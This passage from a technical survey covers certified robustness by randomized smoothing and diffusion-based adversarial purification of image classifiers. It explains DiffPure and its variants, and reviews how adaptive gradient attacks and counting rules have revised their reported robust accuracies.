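Uniform noise draws each value evenly from −λ to λ. Moving the picture by an ℓ1 distance $r$ shifts at most a fraction $r/(2\lambda)$ of the noisy copies outside the region they came from, so the top label loses at most that share of the votes. It keeps its majority if $r<2\lambda(p_A-\tfrac12)$. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise. If its scale is $b$, its density changes by a factor of at most $e^{r/b}$ over an ℓ1 distance $r$. The other labels' combined share, initially at most $1-p_A$, can grow by no more than that factor, so the top label keeps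 its majority if $r<b\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}$.

The table compares the resulting ℓ1 radii for noise of equal standard deviation σ.

| Top label's share | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.69σ | 0.52σ | 0.36σ |
| 90% | 1.39σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ |
| 99% | 1.70σ | 2.33σ | 2.77σ |
| 99.9% | 1.73σ | 3.09σ | 4.39σ |

Uniform noise does best when the votes are divided, while Laplace noise does best when they are nearly unanimous. Uniform noise did better in experiments reported by *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing*, which used networks trained on noise and certified by sampling. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 was 69.8% with uniform noise and 60.4% with the better of two Laplace certificates. At radius 3.0, it was 29.2% and 7.1%. Uniform noise also led on ImageNet, with 30.8% against 18.2% at radius 3.0. A plausible reason is that large radii require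 heavy noise, which divides the votes.

Adding noise to every pixel is a poor defence against an attacker who changes only a few pixels but can change each by any amount. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) instead classify many copies of the picture, each with most of its pixels hidden at random, and take a vote. If each copy shows 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture and the attacker has changed five, 78% of the copies show none of the changed pixels. The attack can therefore change at most 22% of the votes, and a label that starts with more than 72% keeps its majority.

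The dimension matters much less when the attack has only a few parameters. A rotation alters nearly every pixel, and its ℓ2 length can exceed any radius that smoothing certifies, but a single angle describes it. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add the noise to the angle. With a standard deviation of 10° and 97.7% of the votes, the usual formula would give a guarantee of 20° in either direction. However, rotating a digital image twice does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. The certificate therefore needs a separate bound on the interpolation error.

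## How to purify an input with a diffusion model

Purification repairs the input and leaves the classifier unchanged, so one purifier can protect any classifier of the same kind of image. The purifier can be trained without using any particular attack.

Early purifiers used several kinds of generative model. Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) replaced the input with a nearby picture that a generative adversarial network, a model that turns random numbers into pictures, could produce. PixelDefend, from the same year, generated the replacement with a model that predicts pixels one after another. Other purifiers used energy-based models, which give every picture a number, called its energy, that is lower for more natural pictures. These purifiers move the input towards lower energy in many small steps and add a little noise at each one, a procedure called Langevin dynamics.

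None of these earlier purifiers matched adversarial training under adaptive attacks. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) blame the generative models, because generative adversarial networks miss some kinds of picture in the training data and energy-based models produce poor pictures. Diffusion models are less prone to both faults, so Nie and colleagues used one to build a purifier called DiffPure. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) still describes DiffPure as the canonical diffusion-based defence for images.

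### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure takes a diffusion model that someone has already trained and runs it partway. Time $t$ goes from 0, a clean picture, to 1, almost pure noise. The forward process is the stochastic differential equation

$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x\,dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw.$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $\beta(t)$ is the rate of noising, which rises steadily with time, and $dw$ is a tiny fresh draw of Gaussian noise with variance $dt$ in each pixel value. The first term shrinks the picture towards grey and the second adds noise. Nobody has to simulate this equation, because its total effect up to a chosen time $t^*$ is the noising formula from denoised smoothing, applied to the input $x_a$, which may be adversarial:

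$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\;\xi,\qquad \alpha_t=\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds\Big),$$

where ξ is again standard Gaussian noise.

The second stage runs the process backwards from $t^*$ to 0:

$$d\hat x=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[\hat x+2\,s_\theta(\hat x,t)\big]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w.$$

Time now decreases, so $dt$ is negative, and $d\bar w$ is again fresh noise. The term $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the *score*, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy pictures at time $t$. The score gives the change to each pixel value that would make the picture more probable at that noise level. A model that predicts the noise as $\hat\xi$ also gives the score, since $s_\theta=-\hat\xi/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$.

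Nie and colleagues solve the reverse equation in steps of $\Delta=0.001$. Each step computes

$$\hat x\leftarrow \hat x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[\hat x+2\,s_\theta(\hat x,t)\big]\Delta+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z,$$

with new Gaussian noise $z$ every time. The step undoes a little of the shrinking, moves the picture in the direction of the score and adds a small amount of noise. With $t^*=0.1$ this takes 100 passes through the diffusion model. The classifier then labels the final picture.

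β usually rises from 0.1 to 20, which makes $\alpha_{0.1}$ equal to 0.896. In the terms used for smoothing, with pixel values from 0 to 1, DiffPure at $t^*=0.1$ adds noise with σ = 0.17. By comparison, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by up to about 0.03.

### Why adding noise should help

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean pictures after noising up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of adversarial pictures after the same treatment. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Nie and colleagues prove that

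$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|q_t)=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|_2^2\ \le 0.$$

The right-hand side is the negative of an average of squares, so the divergence can only fall as noise accumulates. If the divergence is small by $t^*$, noisy adversarial images look much like noisy clean ones. The exact reverse process turns noisy clean images back into natural ones, so it should do nearly the same for noisy adversarial images.

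This argument holds only if the learned score is accurate at every point the reverse process visits. The model was trained on noisy versions of clean images, so its score may be wrong on noisy adversarial images, and an attacker will look for errors there.

The theorem also doesn't involve labels. If cats and dogs were equally common, an attack that swapped every cat picture in the data for a dog picture and vice versa would leave the clean and adversarial distributions identical, with zero divergence at every $t$, but every label would be wrong. A small perturbation can't do this, but a natural-looking output can still belong to the wrong class. *NADD* (2026) calls it a *purification error* when the reverse process returns a noisy picture to a different class from the one it came from. Even a perfect model makes some of these errors, because a noisy picture could have come from several originals.

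Finally, the divergence can fall and still be large. For a single picture and its attacked version $x+\delta$, the divergence between their noisy copies is $\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. On CIFAR-10, an 8/255 attack can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about ten times the σ of 0.17. Someone who knew both versions could tell which one a noisy copy came from, with less than one mistake in a million. The divergence between the whole populations may be much smaller, but the noise doesn't erase the attack. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also objects that perturbations persist in the noisy picture and can reach the purified one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small local changes and found that they mostly weaken or redirect a perturbation and rarely restore the original.

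Nie and colleagues have a second theorem, which limits how far the purified picture can end up from the clean one. If the score never exceeds a fixed size, then with high probability

$$\|\hat x(0)-x\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2+C_1\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha_{t^*}}-1}+C_2\ln\tfrac{1}{\alpha_{t^*}}.$$

$C_1$ is at least $\sqrt{2d}$ for a picture with $d$ pixel values, and $C_2$ depends on the size of the score. The last two terms are zero at $t^*=0$ and grow with $t^*$, so the bound is a reason to keep $t^*$ small. The bound is never smaller than the length of the attack, so we cannot use it to show that purification brings the picture closer to the original. On CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the middle term alone allows a distance of 13, while the attack has length 1.74.

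### What DiffPure first claimed

The case for DiffPure therefore depends on experiments. Nie and colleagues ran both the standard AutoAttack and its version for random classifiers, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. The table compares DiffPure with the adversarially trained network that had the highest robust accuracy among those in their comparison with a similar architecture and no extra training data.

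| Data and classifier | Attack budget | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 87.5% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 64.0% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
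| ImageNet, DeiT-S transformer | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.6% | 43.2% | 66.5% | 35.5% |

DiffPure's biggest claimed advantage was against attacks not used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, a network trained on ℓ∞ examples had 49.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 19.2% under ℓ2 attacks with perturbations of length 1, and 4.8% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. DiffPure had 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same attacks.

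Later tests lowered these initial figures. The robust accuracies were measured on 512 images, so the 70.6% has a standard error of about two points. The attack is a much larger source of error, because it has to follow gradients back through DiffPure's whole denoising process. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, did this more effectively and reduced the 70.6% to 46.8%.

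### How much noise to add

The choice of $t^*$, which sets how much noise is added, matters most. Too little noise leaves the adversarial perturbation in place, and too much removes content the classifier needs. Nie and colleagues found that as $t^*$ grows, clean accuracy falls steadily, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls. Under a BPDA attack on CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. Larger perturbations need more noise, and defending against StAdv required a $t^*$ of about 0.15.

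The best $t^*$ also depends on the attack used to choose it. Lee and Kim attacked with 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 gradients computed through the purifier at each step. Robust accuracy peaked at $t^*=0.2$, twice the value Nie and colleagues used for this budget. A defender who tunes $t^*$ against a weak attack will probably add too little noise.

Two variations avoid a single fixed $t^*$. Nie and colleagues drew $t^*$ at random from a narrow range around 0.1, which changed robust accuracy from 70.6% to 72.1%, a difference within the error of the test. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets $t^*$ for each picture based on the size of the model's score. An attacker who alters the picture can therefore influence the amount of noise, much as with smoothing methods that choose σ for each picture.

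### Guidance by the input

Heavy noise makes the purified picture drift away from the original. In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this with a method called GDMP, which pulls the picture back towards the input during denoising. An adversarial input is close to its clean original, so keeping the purified picture near the input also keeps it near the original.

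At each reverse step, GDMP adds noise to the input up to the current level, giving $x_{a,t}$, and measures its distance $D$ from the picture that it is denoising. The model would normally draw the next picture from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. GDMP moves that mean to

$$\mu-s_t\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}D(x_t,\,x_{a,t}),\qquad s_t=a\cdot\frac{3\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

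$D$ is either the mean squared error or negative SSIM, which measures the structural similarity of two images. The constant $a$ comes from trial and error. The rest of $s_t$ compares the largest likely noise value, three standard deviations, with the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel. Guidance is therefore strong early, when the noise covers most of the attack, and weak near the end, when copying the input would also copy the attack.

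GDMP also replaces one long purification with several short ones. In one CIFAR-10 setting, it runs four rounds, each adding noise for 36 of the model's 1,000 steps and then removing it, so that later rounds can remove adversarial perturbations left by earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues reported 90.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 70.9% on ImageNet at 4/255. Both figures come from PGD attacks computed on the classifier alone, with no knowledge of the purifier, so they don't meet the white-box standard. Under BPDA, GDMP's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 79.6%. Lee and Kim tested the guidance itself by removing it:

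| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance improves accuracy on clean pictures but makes the defence much weaker. Wang and colleagues designed it to keep the purified picture close to the input, and this weakens the defence because the input during an attack is the attacker's picture. Tests with BPDA did not detect any of this weakening.

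*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) instead uses a robust classifier to guide the reverse process. Any gain over DiffPure may therefore come partly from the classifier's own robustness.

### Steps, samplers and copies

Fewer denoising steps make the generated pictures worse but hardly affect their labels. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) cut the number of steps from 100 to 25 on CIFAR-10. FID, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose from 4.2 to 22.4, while robust accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.0%. A more accurate solver restored most of the image quality and left robust accuracy unchanged. Purification suffers less from the numerical errors that build up when generating from pure noise, because it starts from a picture that is already mostly intact. However, these robust accuracies are far above any that purifiers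 keep under PGD through the full defence, and Lee and Kim found that more denoising steps do help under that attack.

Repeating the whole purification also raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Lee and Kim used eight rounds, with light noise in the first six and heavier noise in the last two, and classified ten purified copies of each picture. Their method reached 55.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure, and had the same clean accuracy as DiffPure. It takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion model for each picture.

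Samplers differ in how much fresh noise they add during denoising, and a deterministic version of the reverse equation adds none. If the forward process is also deterministic, the input comes back unchanged, including the adversarial perturbation, so purification needs some noise. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 70.6% with random denoising and 39.9% with deterministic denoising, and attributed the difference to the randomness. Under Lee and Kim's attack, random denoising reached 44.8% and deterministic denoising 37.2% at $t^*=0.1$, while random denoising was slightly behind at $t^*=0.2$. Lee and Kim's purifiers used only five denoising steps, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the original gap probably came from randomness interfering with the attack.

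Each run gives a different picture, so a defender can purify the input several times and combine the predictions. At $t^*=0.2$, Lee and Kim gained 8.2 points of clean accuracy by combining predictions from 40 purified copies, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. Combining copies averages out accidental purification errors, but it doesn't stop an attack that works on most runs.

### One-step purifiers

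DiffPure is slow. When Nie and colleagues tested it on one graphics card, it took 10.6 seconds to purify and label a CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$, 190 times as long as the classifier alone. An ImageNet image at $t^*=0.15$ took 17 seconds. They concluded that DiffPure was unsuitable for real-time use.

The obvious remedy is to train a second model to do all the denoising at once. A *consistency model* learns to give the same clean picture from every point along a denoising path, so one pass can replace the whole path. This is also a kind of distillation, but what it transfers is speed. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, built a purifier called OSCP in this way from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. OSCP works on a compressed version of the picture and makes two changes to ordinary consistency distillation:

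- During training, it adds adversarial perturbations as well as Gaussian noise, and the model learns to remove both.
- During purification, it extracts an edge map from the input with a fixed formula and uses this to keep the shapes in place.

OSCP purifies an ImageNet image in about 0.1 seconds, while DiffPure takes 11 seconds on the same GPU. Nearly all of the speedup comes from the consistency model. In one test, a consistency model without either of OSCP's changes reached 72.4% robust accuracy, and adding both changes raised this to 75.0%.

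OSCP's main result, 74.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, appears to come from attacks on the classifier alone. DiffPure scores 73.0% in the same comparison but only 40.9% in its own adaptive test. Under an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, with a budget of 8/255 and only ten steps, OSCP scored 59.0% with a ResNet-50 and 34.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 53.8% and 16.6% for DiffPure. The test did not average gradients over random draws, on the grounds that the consistency model is deterministic, but OSCP adds random noise before running that model. OSCP also trains on adversarial examples, so it loses some of purification's independence from particular attacks.

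Dai and colleagues instead save time by blurring away fine detail, where small perturbations are found, then filling the detail back in with a diffusion model trained to sharpen low-resolution images. They report an average speed-up of 44 times over existing diffusion purifiers.

### How purification differs from denoised smoothing

Like diffusion-based denoised smoothing, DiffPure adds noise to an input, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result. DiffPure takes about a hundred denoising steps on one noisy copy and returns that copy's label, while denoised smoothing usually takes one step on each of thousands of copies and counts their labels as votes. Without votes, DiffPure provides no estimate of how close the decision was and no guarantee of robustness.

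Adding the vote, roughly as DensePure does, would not certify DiffPure's robustness at the budgets in its experiments, because its noise is too weak. At σ = 0.17, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify an ℓ2 radius of only 0.65, while an 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10 can have length 1.74. In the ImageNet setting, the radius is at most 0.99 and the attack can have length 6.1. Raising $t^*$ enough to cover those attacks would destroy the image, so the only evidence for DiffPure's robustness at these budgets is that attacks have failed.

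## How to test a purifier and what the tests found

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later tests of the same purifier at the same attack budget have given figures from 62% to 10%. The testers computed better gradients, but they also changed the rule for what counts as a successful attack, so a lower figure does not always come from a stronger attack.

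### Getting a gradient through the purifier

With a purifier in front of the classifier, PGD has to compute its gradient through the whole denoising process. DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers about a hundred times, so the computation is thousands of layers deep. Kang, Song and Li (2023) warn in *DiffAttack* that the gradient can vanish or explode over that depth. Ordinary backpropagation also stores the intermediate results of every layer, so the memory it needs grows with the number of denoising steps. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) could not fit more than 150 steps of an energy-based purifier on their graphics card, even for a single CIFAR-10 picture.

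The purifier also draws new noise on every run, so attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several purified copies of the input. The random error in this average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies. Most tests use 10 to 20 copies. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured the variation in this average for one CIFAR-10 picture and found that it kept falling until about 64 copies.

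Depth and memory are harder to deal with. The published tests have used four methods:

| Method | How the attacker gets a gradient | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Runs the purifier forwards, then computes the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged | The gradient contains nothing about how the purifier reacts to a change |
| Adjoint method | Solves a second differential equation that carries the gradient back along the denoising path | Exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solver corrupt it |
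| Surrogate process | Denoises in fewer, larger steps, for example 10 instead of 100, and backpropagates through those | The gradient belongs to a slightly different purifier |
| Checkpointing | Saves the picture after every step and recomputes one step at a time on the way back | Takes about twice as long, and small coding errors can ruin it |

Only checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the purifier that the defender runs. The attacker first purifies the picture normally and saves each intermediate picture, which takes little space. The attacker then works backward from the last denoising step. For each step, the attacker reloads the picture from before that step, repeats the step with the same noise while recording its internal results, and uses the chain rule to pass the gradient back through it. The attacker then discards the recorded results, so memory holds the internal results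 of only one step at a time.

A wrong gradient makes the attacker search in a worse direction, so mistakes in a test nearly always flatter the defence.

### The 2023 re-evaluations

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure twice with PGD, changing only how they computed the gradient. Robust accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues had used, and 46.8% with the surrogate process, so inaccurate gradients accounted for more than 27 points of the apparent robustness. GDMP, the purifier guided by its own input, lost even more, and DISCO, a purifier that uses no diffusion model, fell from 47.2% under BPDA to zero. SODEF, a defence built on differential equations, kept 57.8% with adjoint gradients and 49.3% with exact ones. Its underlying classifier kept 53.7% without the defence, so adding SODEF made the classifier easier to attack.

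Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, the standard benchmark, was weaker against purifiers than plain PGD with averaged gradients. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. They recommended testing purifiers using PGD, with exact gradients where memory allows and surrogate gradients otherwise.

DiffPure's ℓ2 result held up much better. Under PGD with changes of ℓ2 length 0.5, its accuracy was 79.5%, close to the 78.6% that Nie and colleagues reported. This makes sense because a full ℓ∞ change at 8/255 can be more than three times as long, which makes it harder for the same noise to cover.

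Kang and colleagues tried to get around the depth problem with an additional loss. The purifier passes through each noise level twice, once while adding noise and once while removing it. Their attack, DiffAttack, pushes apart the two pictures at the same level, $x_t$ and $x'_t$, by increasing

$$L_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big],$$

where $d$ is a distance and $w$ a weight for each level. The loss acts at many points along the path, so some of the gradient has a shorter way back to the input. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.9%, almost exactly what Lee and Kim had found without the additional loss.

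Kang and colleagues support their additional loss with a theorem that ties the gap between the two pictures' distributions to errors in the diffusion model's score. The theorem puts an upper limit on a distance that can never exceed 1, but for a full 8/255 change on CIFAR-10, one term of that limit is already about 1.4, so the limit gives no information. The remaining evidence for the loss is experimental, and later experiments mostly went against it.

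### One draw, ten draws or a vote

These tests purified each finished adversarial picture once and checked the label. Suppose that a picture has a 10% chance of fooling the defence on each draw of the noise. A single check records it as a failed attack nine times out of ten. If the attacker submits the same picture ten times and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

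$$1-0.9^{10}=0.65.$$

Checking each picture only once also cannot distinguish between very different defences. One defence might always fail on half of the pictures and never on the rest, while another fails half the time on every picture. Both would score about 50%. If each picture is submitted ten times, the first defence holds every time on half of the pictures, and the second on about one in a thousand.

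Kassis and colleagues call the single-draw test statistically invalid, which seems too strong. Its average over a test set is an unbiased estimate of how often one submission gets the right label, which is the right measure for an attacker with one attempt. But the estimate can be noisy. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, Du and colleagues got single-draw accuracies between 48.3% and 58.3%. With 50 purified copies of each picture, the range was 55.0% to 58.3%.

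Two alternatives are common. Under the *worst-case* rule, an attack succeeds if any of N purified copies gets the wrong label. Under the *majority* rule, the defender classifies N purified copies and returns the most frequent label, so the attacker has to cause more than half of them to be misclassified. The majority rule also changes the defence, because the defender has to purify every input N times.

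The worst-case rule is more realistic for some applications than for others. The 2024 paper on the DiffHammer attack sets N to ten by analogy with a login system that blocks a user after repeated failures. Kassis and colleagues reply that filters for spam, phishing and illegal images usually keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can resubmit as often as they like. Someone who sends the same picture to thousands of inboxes also gets thousands of draws. The rule fits badly where one error does little harm. A car that photographs the same sign thirty times a second gets a fresh draw with each frame, but it can combine the frames before it acts, which makes the majority rule more realistic.

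Always using the same noise for the same picture would not help much, because the attacker could get new noise by slightly changing one pixel.

### DiffHammer and DiffBreak

Kaibo Wang and colleagues built DiffHammer on the idea that only some denoising paths are vulnerable and that gradients from the rest misdirect the attack. They reported that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.7% under the worst-case rule, compared with 36.9% under ordinary PGD. *DiffBreak*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, disputes their explanation. Kassis and colleagues inspected DiffHammer's code and found that it denoised in small steps but computed gradients for steps twice as large, using pictures saved from the small steps. On a test picture, the resulting error was about as large as the gradient itself.

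They found other mistakes of this kind. A widely used solver stores time in a slightly different numerical format from the code that recomputes the steps, and the rounding differences build up. At DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the error was again as large as the gradient. For guided purifiers such as GDMP, earlier attacks had ignored the input's effect on the guidance, and the error was more than ten thousand times as large as the gradient. Errors this large would misdirect any attack, though each was measured on a single CIFAR-10 image and its size may not be typical.

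Kassis and colleagues then repeated the attacks with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 test images, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a large classifier, WideResNet-70-16. The first column of numbers gives the accuracies DiffHammer had reported.

| Purifier | Attack | Any of ten, as first reported | Any of ten, corrected | Majority of ten, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
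| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Standard | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

DiffPure's accuracy under attack is 17.19% if a single misclassification in ten purifications counts as a successful attack, and 39.45% if the defender takes a majority vote. With 256 pictures, the standard errors are about 2.4 and 3.1 points. Kassis and colleagues gave no error bars because these would have taken too much computation. The standard attack is PGD in the first column and AutoAttack in the others, so better gradients may not explain the whole drop.

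Kassis and colleagues conclude that the specialised attacks are no better than the standard one once the gradients are computed correctly. This looks correct for DiffPure under majority voting, where the three results differ by at most three pictures. Under the worst-case rule, DiffHammer broke 18 more pictures than the standard attack, a gap of more than two standard errors if the runs were independent. Kassis and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, but it may be a real advantage.

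The worst-case figures also exaggerate how weak DiffPure is. The attack runs for up to 100 steps, purifies ten copies of the picture at each step and stops at the first wrong label, so it gets up to a thousand chances to succeed. Suppose the chance of a wrong label stays at one in 200 per purified copy. The search would then find a failure 99% of the time, but if the picture it found were submitted ten more times, there would be only a 5% chance of at least one wrong label. Du and colleagues object more generally that counting the first failure during the search can overstate an attack's strength.

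The counting rule strongly affects the measured accuracy. Against BPDA, a weak attack on purifiers, DiffPure's accuracy was 72.27% under majority voting and 32.81% under the worst-case rule. The worst-case rule would also lower accuracy on clean pictures, since DiffPure mislabels some of them on some draws. But Kassis and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of 89.06% with one copy per picture, so the drop from 89% to 17% compares one draw per picture with many.

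On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255 and with eight copies per picture, the pattern was similar:

| Purifier | Classifier | Clean, one copy | Any of eight | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure | DeiT-S transformer | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP | DeiT-S transformer | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

DiffAttack did worse than the standard attack in this test. Under majority voting, the DeiT-S classifier protected by DiffPure kept 42.21% accuracy against DiffAttack, nine points more than against the standard attack.

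Exact gradients strengthened attacks less than the dispute over them suggests. Under majority voting on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 43.75% with Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients and 39.45% with exact ones. In a single-draw test, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point. Passing some version of the gradient through the purifier seems to matter most.

### MEFA and the figures that agree

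Du and colleagues avoid counting failures caused by chance by separating the attack from the test. They run the attack with exact gradients, save one adversarial picture for each original, and then purify that picture 50 times and average the classifier's outputs. On pictures produced by DiffAttack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.6% under this test, compared with the 46.9% that Kang and colleagues had published.

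Their main experiments used 510 CIFAR-10 images and PGD with 100 steps. Besides DiffPure, they tested a purifier with a discrete-time diffusion model and an energy-based purifier that Hill had helped propose in 2021, which takes 1,500 denoising steps. All figures in the table use 50 copies.

| Purifier | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255, BPDA | ℓ∞ 8/255, exact | ℓ2 0.5, BPDA | ℓ2 0.5, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
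| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| Energy-based | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% | 73.1% | 41.8% |

No attack had broken the energy-based purifier since 2021 because nobody could fit its gradients into memory. Its 6.1% is for a version retrained with a smoother network to make the gradients usable, but the original and retrained versions scored about the same under BPDA.

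Du and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD on DiffPure and got nearly the same result, 42.8% compared with 41.8%. AutoAttack may therefore have done poorly in Lee and Kim's tests more because of how they ran it than because it is fundamentally unsuited to purifiers.

The next table lists results for DiffPure with the same classifier, WideResNet-28-10, at 8/255. It includes a 2025 test by Yiming Liu and colleagues that used checkpointing, but Kassis and colleagues say its gradients were faulty.

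| Test | Gradient | Copies per picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 1 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 1 | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | With additional loss | 1 | 46.9% |
| Yiming Liu and colleagues | Checkpointed | 1 | 62.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointed | 1 | 48.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointed | 1 | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointed | 50, averaged | 42.8% |

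Excluding the tests by Nie and by Liu, results from four groups with different code and different test pictures agree to within about five points. They suggest that DiffPure classifies somewhat under half of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The adversarially trained network that Nie and colleagues used for comparison kept 65.2% accuracy under attack, so DiffPure trails it by roughly twenty points instead of leading by the five they reported.

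The deficit is less clear in other tests. For ℓ2 changes of length 0.5, DiffPure scored 77.7%, about the same as the 78.3% that adversarial training scored in the original comparison. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2, while the adversarially trained networks had scored 37.9% and 39.3%. They used only 100 ImageNet images, so the second gap is within the margin of error.

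### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why purification fails. Let $T(x,\omega)$ be the purified picture, where ω stands for all the random noise drawn along the way, and let $F_y$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If everything is smooth enough, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[F_y(T(x,\omega))\big]=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\nabla_x F_y(T(x,\omega))\big].$$

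The left side is the direction in which the true label's average probability changes fastest. The right side is the average of the gradients from individual draws, which is what EOT estimates. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of draws. An attacker who backpropagates correctly and averages enough draws therefore follows the gradient of the whole defence and doesn't need a special loss for purifiers.

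The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that such an attack targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier and in effect changes the model's parameters to make it produce adversarial pictures. But the parameters stay fixed, and the diffusion model's output changes because the attack changes its input. The claim about the target comes from writing the average as a sum over denoising paths, where the classifier's answer for each final picture is fixed and only the probabilities of the paths depend on the input. In the equation above, the same gradient also passes through the classifier.

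The theorem also describes only the direction of the search. It doesn't include ε, so it gives no indication of how far an attacker can get within a budget. For example, the same equation holds in denoised smoothing when a diffusion model denoises in one step, yet no attack inside the certified radius can change the winning label. Purifiers can't be assumed to project every input back to safety whatever the attacker does, but the evidence that DiffPure is weak at 8/255 comes entirely from the experiments.

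### Attacks outside the norm ball

DiffPure kept some robustness under majority voting, and Kassis and colleagues suspected that the noise was masking the attack. An ordinary attack changes each pixel separately, producing fine-grained patterns that random noise easily masks. They therefore adapted a method for removing watermarks from pictures into an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels.

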